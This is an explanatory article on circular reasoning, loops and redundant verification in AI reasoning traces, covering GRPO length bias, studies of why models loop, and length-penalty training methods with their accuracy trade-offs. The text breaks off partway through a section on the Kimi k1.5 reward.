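# Circular reasoning and filler in AI chains of thought, and whether shorter reasoning is better reasoning

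## What is a chain of thought, and what counts as circular reasoning or filler in it?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It produces one token at a time, based on all the text before it, including what it has just written. A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it gives a final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the term for a series of intermediate reasoning steps. Given eight worked examples in its prompt, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, wrote out its own steps and set a new best score on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems that researchers still use often.

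In 2022, the steps appeared because the prompt contained examples. A reasoning model writes much longer steps without such examples because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 made this type of model popular in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning anyone could read. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) warns that the name "reasoning model" means only that the model outputs an intermediate trace, whether or not it reasons as people do. Reasoning models are now standard in new releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models of July 2026 each offer about five or six settings for reasoning effort, which make the model reason for fewer or more tokens.

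*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) explains the benefit of writing steps down in terms of the depth of the computation. A language model runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, but some problems need a search whose number of steps depends on the problem. A fixed number of layers can't accommodate that, so the model writes down where the search has got to, reads that back and continues. Part of a chain of thought is therefore working notes, and a chain of thought on a hard problem may be long for a good reason. Length becomes a problem when the model keeps writing after the search is over.

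### Training on the answer alone

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. With a verifiable reward, a program scores the final answer automatically, by comparing a number with the known result or running the model's code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training an experimental first model, R1-Zero, this way. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. Over training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer.

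The update rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from DeepSeek's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, the model produces a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts with reasoning and an answer. R1-Zero produced 16. The check scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each rollout's score (the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation), then makes rollouts above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. If the reward is 1 or 0 and 12 of the 16 rollouts are right, the mean is 0.75, so each correct rollout gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75, or about +0.58 and −1.73 after the division. Every token in a rollout receives the same number, so the multiplication that solved the problem and the fifth re-check of it get equal credit. The original formula also has a separate length bias. As *Reinforcement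 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the value of a completion is entirely relative to its peers on the same prompt. If all 16 rollouts are right, they all score at the mean, and the reward does not favor the tidy ones over the rambling ones.

Distillation is a cheaper way to make a reasoning model. Developers train a smaller model, the student, on text written by a stronger model, the teacher. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models from R1 this way. A student trained on the teacher's whole reasoning traces also learns to imitate the detours in them.

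### A labelled trace

In an invented problem, a school receives 4 crates of 12 oranges each, and 9 of the oranges are rotten. How many can the school hand out? A reasoning model might write something like this before it answers:

| Line | Text of the trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Okay, let me think about this carefully. | Empty phrase |
| 2 | There are 4 crates with 12 oranges each, and 9 oranges are rotten. | Restatement |
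| 3 | 4 × 12 = 48, so 48 oranges arrived. | Needed step |
| 4 | 48 − 9 = 39, so the school can hand out 39. | Needed step |
| 5 | Check: 39 + 9 = 48, and 48 ÷ 4 = 12 per crate, as the problem states. | Useful check |
| 6 | Wait, let me make sure. 4 × 12 is 48, and 48 minus 9 is 39. | Repeated check |
| 7 | But could "rotten" mean only bruised? No, rotten ones are out, so 39. But could "rotten" mean only bruised? No, they are out, so 39. But could "rotten" mean … | Loop |

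Lines 3 and 4 solve the problem. The check in line 5 is useful because it works backwards from 39 to 12, a number given in the problem, and would probably have exposed a mistake in the multiplication or subtraction. Line 6 repeats the same two calculations in the same order and catches little that line 5 would miss. The question in line 7 about the word "rotten" is reasonable to ask once, and the line becomes a loop only when it repeats the question without adding anything new.

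*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) annotates a real trace, R1's response to a GSM8K problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. R1 reached the right total, 3 bolts, then reconsidered what "half that much" refers to three times, with the same result each time. The paper calls this rumination. In the traces studied, R1 typically states the problem, works out an interim answer, goes back over it in one or more further cycles, and then commits to a final answer. Later cycles sometimes try a new approach, and the paper grants that moderate rumination may be useful as a check, so a "wait" in the text is not enough to show that the reasoning is circular or filler.

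### Four things that go by similar names

In logic, an argument is circular when it uses its conclusion as one of its premises. *R-PRM* (2025) defines circularity similarly, as conclusions coming back as premises. Nothing in the orange trace is circular. A circular version would be "Suppose 39 oranges are left. Then 39 + 9 = 48 arrived, and 48 − 9 = 39, so 39 are left." The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that 39 are left, because the same steps would "confirm" 30 or 200. Line 5 of the trace is not circular because it ends on a number from the problem. The circular argument is shorter than the seven-line trace, so short reasoning can still be circular.

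Much of the research on reasoning models uses "circular" more loosely. *PRMBench* (2025), a test for models that grade reasoning steps, classes circular logic as a kind of redundancy and defines it as reasoning that returns to an earlier step. Line 6 would arguably count under that definition, though it contains no fallacy. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) inserted five kinds of useless step into GSM8K solutions: duplicates, paraphrases, needless subdivisions, irrelevant remarks and "circular" steps. Every inserted step had to be true and could not advance the solution, so even the circular ones are not errors. Lee and Yu object that automatic graders mostly check whether a step is true and seldom whether it is needed.

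A loop, by contrast, is repetition in the text, so an annotator can spot one without following the mathematics. *Right On Q* (2026) labels a passage as a loop only if one unit, such as a sentence, a formula or a digit, repeats about eight times in a row with at most trivial changes, or if the stretch where the model is stuck runs for about 1,000 characters. A derivation that the model redoes in different words does not count, "however unproductive". Line 7 would need several more repetitions to count.

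Despite its title, *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about loops. It distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks of the types they had seen cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. On LoopBench, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 looped in 62% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in its thinking mode looped in just under 5%. On the 2025 AIME problems, the small model's rate was 6.67%, or two problems in thirty. Because LoopBench is designed to provoke loops, the 62% figure should not be read as a rate for ordinary use. Duan and colleagues also found that sentences begin to repeat in meaning before they repeat in wording, so the line between looping and re-checking is less clear than the labelling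 rules suggest.

Most of the waste that people complain about comes from the model verifying an answer it already has, rather than from a fallacy or text stuck in a loop. *ENTRA* (2026) uses the term "redundant verification" for re-checking conclusions that the model has already deduced. *APR* (2026) splits each trace where the reasoning first reaches the final answer, and reports that the rest is mostly repeated verification that rarely changes the answer.

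In December 2024, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) described this habit and named it overthinking. Asked what 2 plus 3 is, the early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution, 39 tokens long, was correct. Later ones confirmed the sum in binary and in Roman numerals, and several repeated a strategy the model had already used. Models of this type spent on average about twenty times as many tokens on the question as conventional ones. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution had the right answer in more than 92% of the responses that contained it anywhere.

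Overthinking is most usefully defined as reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) instead starts from the length of the reasoning, which is easier to count but less informative.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* by cutting each correct trace off after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and making the model answer immediately each time. They called a step redundant if it came after the earliest cut at which the model answered correctly. Across four reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems, between 61% and 93% of steps were redundant.

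That figure includes more than repetition, because the test counts every step the model can do without as redundant. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median trace needed only its opening step, and R1's traces, for example, typically open by restating the problem. If a model can answer 39 right after line 2, the test counts lines 3 and 4 as redundant too, although they are the entire solution. When Zhai and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4o mini, answer from the same truncated traces, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%.

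Filler is text whose content contributes nothing to the solution. Line 1 is pure filler, and line 2 nearly is. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) lists equivalents from programming: steps that restate the task description, and steps that restate a plan the model has already laid out. Filler doesn't have to repeat anything, and it can come long before the answer. Nobody can tell from the words alone whether the model still computes something while writing filler.

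### What "better reasoning" could mean

A longer chain of thought uses more processor time and energy, and it keeps the user waiting. Zhai and colleagues write that users of reasoning models routinely wait tens of seconds before an answer begins. Length also affects supervision. A monitor, meaning a person or a second model that reads the chain of thought to detect a given behaviour, has more to read when the chain is long. But if training has shortened it too much, it may no longer contain any evidence of that behaviour.

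Reasoning can be cheaper and faster without being better, however, and "better reasoning" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. The first is more correct answers, which is the simplest to measure and is what training with a verifiable reward reinforces.

It can also mean sounder steps. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) separates groundedness, whether a step is true to the question and the evidence, from validity, whether the step is free of errors. On one common reading, a valid step follows from the earlier steps or at least does not contradict them. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) adds a test of usefulness, labeling each step as correct and helpful, correct but making no progress, or wrong. Lines 1, 2 and 6 of the orange trace would get the second label.

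Or it can mean text that shows what led the model to its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to assess validity and faithfulness directly, because a correct answer reveals so little about the process behind it. For example, a model that had met the orange problem in its training data could recall the answer, 39, and still write lines 3 and 4. Both steps would be valid, but the model would not have used them to reach its answer.

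A trace can do well in one sense and badly in another. The circular argument about the oranges reaches the right number by worthless steps, and the recalled answer comes with good steps that don't show where it came from. If training removed lines 1, 2, 6 and 7, the answer would still be 39 and the remaining steps would be as sound as before. But line 7, though silly, was the only line that showed a reader that the meaning of "rotten" had been in doubt.

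## Why do reasoning models repeat themselves?

Repetition has several causes, and more than one can affect the same model. The original GRPO formula penalizes wrong answers less when they are long. A model that has learned a difficult step badly may fall back on an easy one, such as restating the problem. Once a passage has repeated a few times, another repeat becomes more likely. Models also often keep writing after they reach the correct answer. Researchers have changed some of these suspected causes and seen the repetition change too, but for others they have found only correlations.

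### A lighter penalty for long wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same score, but its original formula then divides that score by the number of tokens in the rollout. If a wrong rollout scores −1, each token gets −0.001 when the rollout is 1,000 tokens long but only −0.0001 when it is 10,000 tokens long, so the update discourages each token in the longer rollout a tenth as strongly. For correct rollouts, the same division gives each token a larger reward when the rollout is short. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the formula therefore favors short correct answers and long wrong ones.

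The responses of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew longer throughout training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues suspected that the formula caused some of the growth. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum length of a rollout. If that maximum is 10,000 tokens, every token in both wrong rollouts gets −0.0001, and the long rollout receives ten times the total penalty of the short one. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to problems that almost all or almost none of the rollouts solve.

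Liu and colleagues compared the two formulas by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with each on competition mathematics. At first, responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five test sets, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. This is fairly strong evidence that the formula affects length, because the experiment changed the formula directly. But responses grew under both formulas, so the bias can't explain all of the growth.

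Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length outside GRPO, in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm whose definition doesn't include it.

Later work mostly supports the diagnosis. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses, as the arithmetic predicts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated a comparison between training on correct and on incorrect samples, this time with the corrected formula. The performance trends stayed the same, so the length bias had not caused them.

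GRPO doesn't always make responses longer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, applied ordinary GRPO to models that already wrote long chains of thought, and the chains got shorter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 went from 4,882 tokens per response to 3,907 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while its accuracy barely changed. GRPO can shorten or lengthen responses because dividing by response length favors short correct answers as well as long wrong ones.

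A long wrong answer might contain five new attempts or the same attempt five times, so length alone does not show repetition. Reinforcement learning also did not create the habit of stopping to reconsider. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it wrote "Aha", "wait" and promises to verify the problem even before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses containing such phrases were not necessarily more accurate than those without them.

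### Easy steps in place of hard ones

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) investigates why a model would write the same sentence hundreds of times by looking at what models fail to learn. Its experiments depend on a setting called temperature. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked.

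Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperature, and all looped less as the temperature rose. These are the rates at temperature 0 for six of them (the number in each name gives the size in billions of parameters):

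| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

Within each family, smaller models loop more. The OpenThinker3 students learned from a teacher that loops in 4% of its responses. A student that had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop about as often, but the smaller student looped in 30% of its responses, so most of its looping must come from mistakes in what it learned. Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

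Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, looping more on easy problems. They would often find the answer, present it, and then get stuck announcing that they were about to give it in plain text. Versions of Phi-4 and some Qwen models without reasoning training hardly looped. Pipis and colleagues suspect that reasoning models loop more because reasoning traces contain so much restating and backtracking, which gives a model something easy to return to.

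All these comparisons are correlational, since models of different sizes and families differ in many ways. To test the explanation directly, Pipis and colleagues built an artificial task that they fully controlled. It used maps with a start point, a junction one step away, and five branches from the junction, only one of which ended at the goal. They trained a small network of the same type as a language model, with 85 million parameters, on written records of walks through these maps. At every point, the walker moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

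The model can easily learn to jump back to the start, which the problem always names, but choosing a branch is hard because it must work out where each one ends before it writes the first step. A model that can't tell the five branches apart splits their combined probability of 0.7 evenly, giving each 0.14, while the jump back still has 0.3. Going back is then its most probable move at the junction, although the correct branch was the most probable in the training walks. At temperature 0, the model repeatedly walks from the start to the junction and jumps back.

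More generally, if the walker jumps back with probability *p* and the model can't distinguish *n* branches, jumping back is the model's most likely next step whenever *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* at 0.3, three branches are enough. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but the model isn't weighing risks. The easy option ranks first because the rest of the probability is split among the branches.

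The trained network behaved as predicted. At temperature 0, it reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, while choosing a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time. When Pipis and colleagues shortened the branches, which made the choice at the junction easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared. In this artificial setting, the difficulty of the next step causes loops.

This is harder to establish in real models, but one trace fits well. An AIME problem asks about twelve letters grouped into six pairs, with each pair arranged alphabetically to form a "word". OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the pairings correctly, then restated how a word is formed until it ran out of tokens. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace off just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue from there 50 times at temperature 0.7. By GPT-5's grading, 34 of the teacher's continuations contained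 an insight needed for the solution, compared with only one of the student's.

Loops also appeared when no step was hard. In a second version of the task, each training walk took one of the five branches at random, followed it to its end, and started again if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The network came close, but its small errors persisted, so a branch that was slightly more probable than the others on one visit to the junction was usually the most probable on the next visit too. At temperature 0, the network always takes the most probable branch, however small the difference. It went down its most-visited branch nearly 12 times per walk on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases.

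The network might do this partly because it copies its own earlier choice. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the move it ranked second, which it never took at temperature 0, also stayed the same across 60% of consecutive visits. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favor branches the walker had not yet tried, the network stopped revisiting branches and always found the goal.

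OpenThinker3-1.5B also repeated itself on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times. These restarts were at least attempts to make progress, whereas in the letter-pair problem the model kept repeating a fact it had already established.

Raising the temperature breaks loops by letting the model occasionally take a less probable step. This is enough if the errors in learning are small. In the task with equally good branches, it brought accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were no longer than a perfect learner's. It wasn't enough in the task with the hard junction. Even after Pipis and colleagues added some exploration of wrong branches to the training walks, the network's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. The network still gave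 the correct branch too little probability, so it wandered before reaching the goal.

The OpenThinker3 students show the same pattern on AIME. At high temperature they rarely loop, but they still write longer responses than their teacher. This is why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. They would rather reduce the errors themselves, for example by finding the steps in a teacher's trace that a student finds hard and adding short hints there. (They have since retrained the small networks to fix an error in the original experiments, which changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions.)

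### Repetition that feeds on itself

A loop also becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. In OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping traces, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect in the hard-junction task by making one training example in a thousand a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. At a temperature of 0.2, this raised the average number of returns to the start from about 6 to about 34 and halved accuracy. A few repetitive documents in a language model's training data could plausibly have the same effect.

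In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan and colleagues studied this stage with LoopBench. Three of its seven task types are calculations that require long strings of digits, and the other four involve tracking a long chain of dependent steps. The instructions require the model to show every step, which makes long, repetitive output more likely.

Duan and colleagues found numerical loops in every type of model they tested. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced them on 17% of tasks, and a conventional Qwen model of the same size on 19%. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, with rates of 45% for the distilled model and under 1% for the conventional one. This gap is consistent with the suspicion that training on traces full of reconsideration makes statement loops more likely.

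The two papers disagree about model size. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either size or distillation, and concluded that looping comes from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity. Their figures are mixed. Among Qwen models distilled from R1, the total loop rate falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, while among Qwen3 models it stays near 30% at every size. A distilled 8-billion-parameter model from a later DeepSeek release looped on only 15% of tasks. Pipis and colleagues compared models within families and with their teachers, using ordinary competition problems at temperature 0. This is a cleaner test of what a student model failed to learn. LoopBench may push models of any size past what they can do.

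To explain how statement loops begin, Duan and colleagues examined hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes each token. They sorted the hidden states of the sentences in a trace into 200 clusters, so that sentences with similar meanings tended to share a cluster. Before a loop, the trace started cycling through the same few clusters while the wording was still changing. Typically the model had got stuck and kept retrying, with many sentences starting with "But" or "Wait". But returning to the same idea doesn't always lead to a loop, as when R1 ruminated over the robe problem and still gave the right answer.

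Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of the loop to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In the models they examined, attention is concentrated on the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens, with little in between, so it forms a V shape when plotted along the text. This usually works well, but once the recent text consists of repeated sentences, the model attends mostly to those sentences, which makes another copy more likely. The new copy then becomes part of the recent text. Digits can fill the recent text in the same way during a long calculation.

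The evidence for this account is weaker than for the length bias or the hard junction. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping samples with 50 normal ones and found more words like "But" and "Wait", and more attention to them, just before loops. This correlation doesn't show that the words cause the loop, because a model stuck on a hard problem might produce both. Showing that attention sustains the loop would require changing the attention and seeing whether the model stops looping.

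The warning signs may help predict loops even if they don't cause them. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to score how loop-like each sentence's hidden state is. For each new sentence, their method adds the score, minus the average score for normal text, to a running total that can't fall below zero. One odd sentence has little effect, but a run of them raises the total. If the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, the method predicts a loop.

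Across eight open models, the detector caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops before the exact repetition began, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal traces. Unlike ordinary use, the test set had roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces. If the detector performed equally well on the AIME 2025 problems, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rarely looped, more than four in five of its alarms would be false. It could be good enough to trigger a closer look, but not to cut off the reasoning automatically.

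Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar signal with *Word Salad Chopper*, a method for cutting useless repetition short. They trained a linear classifier that could detect such repetition from the hidden state at the break after each chunk of reasoning. The paper's subtitle describes models as wasting these tokens "self-knowingly", which is a strong word for what the experiment shows. The network contains information that a classifier can use to detect the repetition, but the model keeps repeating itself.

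This kind of work requires access to a model's internals, so it relies on open models, most of them with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Duan and colleagues also ran LoopBench on several commercial models but could only count loops in the output. Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode looped on about 5% of tasks, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 on about 16%. All of these models date from 2025. Newer commercial models may loop less, and when they do loop, outside researchers can't check whether the causes are the same.

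### Carrying on past the answer

Most overthinking never becomes a loop. Huang and colleagues, at Beihang University and ByteDance, measure how much a model keeps writing after it reaches the correct answer. They divide the number of the step where that answer first appears by the total number of steps. In the orange problem, 39 first appears in line 4 of 7, so the ratio is 4/7, or about 0.57. A ratio of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it wrote the correct answer.

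They applied the measure to three open models on MATH-500. In more than half of the correct responses, the answer appeared before the last step. In one example, the model reached it after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. Models with more training or greater ability did not do substantially better.

However, the ratio measures how much text comes after the first correct answer, not how much of that text the model could safely have left out. It relies on an answer key that the researchers have and the model doesn't. When a model first writes 39, it may have good reason to check the result, but the ratio counts a sensible first check and a pointless fifth one the same way. The ratio also covers only responses that end correctly. If a late check corrects a wrong answer, the correct answer first appears near the end, so the response looks efficient even though it contains plenty of checking.

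Huang and colleagues go further and argue that models implicitly know when to stop. A model ends its chain of thought by producing a special stop token. Normally, the software builds one chain, choosing each token from the probabilities at that point. Huang and colleagues instead grew several chains side by side and kept those the model was most confident in overall, measured by average log-probability per token over the whole chain so far.

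On 100 problems from MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 got 84% right with ordinary sampling and used 3,419 tokens on average. With the search, which kept four chains at a time, it got 92% right with 2,609 tokens. When the search kept chains based only on the probability of their latest token, responses were even shorter but accuracy dropped to 79%, so the gain did not come just from stopping sooner. When it kept chains for their overall confidence, the stop token consistently ranked first as soon as it appeared among the candidates.

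So the model's own probabilities can pick out chains that are both short and good, and ordinary sampling often misses them. But the stop token ranked first at the end of chains that the search had selected. This doesn't show that, in an ordinary rambling trace, the model detects that it is finished when it first writes the answer.

The training experiment is better evidence about the cause. Huang and colleagues trained models with GRPO in groups of eight rollouts per problem. They compared ordinary sampling for all eight with a version in which two came from a step-by-step form of the search, called SAGE. Ordinary GRPO shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 from 3,871 tokens to 3,219. With SAGE they fell to 2,141, and accuracy was 93% instead of 92%. The trained models also stopped at the correct answer more often, without the search at test time. Since only two rollouts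 per group differed, a good part of the overrun must depend on which examples the model learns from.

Accuracy did not improve in every case. With a related training method, SAGE halved the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on AIME 2025, from 18,342 to 9,183 tokens, but accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.0%. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reported no loss of accuracy. AIME is a short exam, so a drop this small could be noise.

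Huang and colleagues attribute models' tendency to keep reasoning longer than necessary to the verifiable reward used in training. An extra check doesn't reduce the reward, but a wrong answer forfeits all of it, so training favors redundancy over the risk of error. This explanation is plausible, and a direct test would be to penalize extra tokens.

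## How can training make reasoning shorter?

If a verifiable reward doesn't penalize extra checks, the obvious remedy is a length penalty, which lowers the training reward of longer rollouts. A correct answer in 5,000 tokens then gets a lower reward than a correct answer in 500. It is hard to remove the waste without also removing needed steps, because in most designs every token in a rollout gets the same credit.

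### Paying less for long correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed a formula that several later papers reuse or modify:

reward = *correct* × (1 − *a* × sigmoid(*z*))

Here *correct* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *a*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity *z* is the rollout's length minus the mean length of the correct rollouts on the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of their lengths. A correct answer to a problem that needs 10,000 tokens therefore isn't penalized more just because the problem is hard. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts *z* to a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for a rollout of average length and close to 1 for a very long one. Because *a* is below 1, even a very long correct answer earns more than a wrong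 one.

Suppose *a* is 0.4 and a model solves a problem four times, in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. The mean length is 3,000 and the standard deviation is about 1,871. Arora and Zanette then score each rollout by subtracting the mean reward of the other rollouts in its group. The result depends on whether the group also contains a wrong answer:

| Rollout | *z* | Reward | Score if the group has one wrong rollout | Score if it has none |
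|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | −1.07 | 0.90 | +0.32 | +0.12 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | −0.53 | 0.85 | +0.26 | +0.06 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | +1.60 | 0.67 | +0.03 | −0.18 |
| Wrong, any length | – | 0 | −0.80 | – |

If the group contains a wrong rollout, the longest correct answer scores about +0.03, so training makes it slightly more likely. If every rollout is correct, the same answer scores about −0.18, so training makes it less likely. Groups without a wrong answer come mostly from easy problems. On those problems, training can discourage a long correct answer even though it gets a higher reward than a wrong one would, because the group contains no wrong answer to compare it with.

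When all four attempts succeed, the penalty is meant to make the model prefer the short one, which is reasonable up to a point. But if the 6,000-token rollout was long because the model checked its work, training also discourages checking, and the model may then check less on harder problems where it matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one way around this, a method called DRPO. It gives shorter correct rollouts more weight but normalizes the weights only among correct rollouts, so the signal for a correct answer stays positive at any length. The paper also describes ALP, which sets the strength of the penalty for each problem according to how often the model solves it.

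Arora and Zanette trained two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used 3,200 problems, eight rollouts per problem and only 100 steps of reinforcement learning. For the 7B model, the results were as follows:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
| *a* = 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 tokens | 92.7%, 3,340 tokens | 53.7%, 11,725 tokens |
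| *a* = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 tokens | 92.1%, 2,824 tokens | 51.3%, 10,893 tokens |
| *a* = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 tokens | 88.3%, 1,978 tokens | 53.3%, 9,209 tokens |
| *a* = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 tokens | 83.3%, 1,719 tokens | 51.3%, 9,832 tokens |

At *a* = 0.2, the model used about 55% fewer tokens on average across the three tests and lost about 4.5% of its original accuracy. The reduction in tokens was much larger on the grade-school problems of GSM8K (85%) than on AIME (30%). Raising *a* to 0.4 saved another 143 tokens per GSM8K problem but lowered accuracy by almost seven more points, which is a poor trade. Reinforcement learning with no length penalty (*a* = 0) already shortened responses by 11% to 17%, so the penalty accounts for only part of the reduction.

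Supervised training is simpler. Developers sample several solutions to each problem, keep the shortest correct one, and train the model to imitate it. Arora and Zanette tried this on the same 7B model, and its AIME accuracy fell from 55.7% to 20.0%. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, tried it on the 1.5B model, but responses became only 2% shorter and accuracy barely changed. The method seems sensitive to its settings. Unlike reinforcement learning, it also gives the model no feedback on its failed attempts to be brief.

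### Why accuracy can collapse

Arora and Zanette deliberately left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every rollout in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty, so the differences and their standard deviation are both proportional to *a*, and dividing one by the other cancels *a* out. In the example with four correct rollouts, GRPO would give the 6,000-token answer a score of −1.59 whether *a* was 0.4 or 0.04. Lowering *a* would therefore not weaken the pressure towards short answers, at least on easy problems. When Arora and Zanette restored the division, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

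Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, saw a similar collapse in a stronger model. They trained Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the same sigmoid penalty at *a* = 0.2 and with GRPO's division in place. At first the penalty worked well. One checkpoint kept the original model's average accuracy over five tests, about 82%, with 45% fewer tokens. After 40 steps accuracy started to decline, and by the end of training it had collapsed on the hardest problems:

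| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4%, 2,370 tokens | 94.6%, 250 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 93.4%, 5,577 tokens | 86.0%, 507 tokens |
| AMC 2023 | 91.3%, 9,452 tokens | 75.9%, 874 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 74.1%, 15,326 tokens | 32.1%, 2,037 tokens |

A developer who tested only on GSM8K would have missed the damage and reported a ninefold saving for less than one point of accuracy.

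Dai and colleagues' remedy, GRPO-λ, applies the length penalty to only some problems. It ranks the problems in each batch by the share of rollouts that solved them. The top fifth get the penalty, and the rest get the plain reward of 1 or 0. The trained model used 47% fewer tokens than the original and averaged 83.4% accuracy, and its AIME accuracy held at 74.4%. GRPO-λ still discourages long correct answers, but only on problems the model solves often enough to tolerate some loss of accuracy. The training curves cover only 100 steps, so they show that GRPO-λ delays the collapse seen under the plain penalty, but not that it prevents it.

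Another suspected cause is penalizing the length of wrong answers. The Kimi k1.5 model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a reward of this kind. It calculated

*λ* = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

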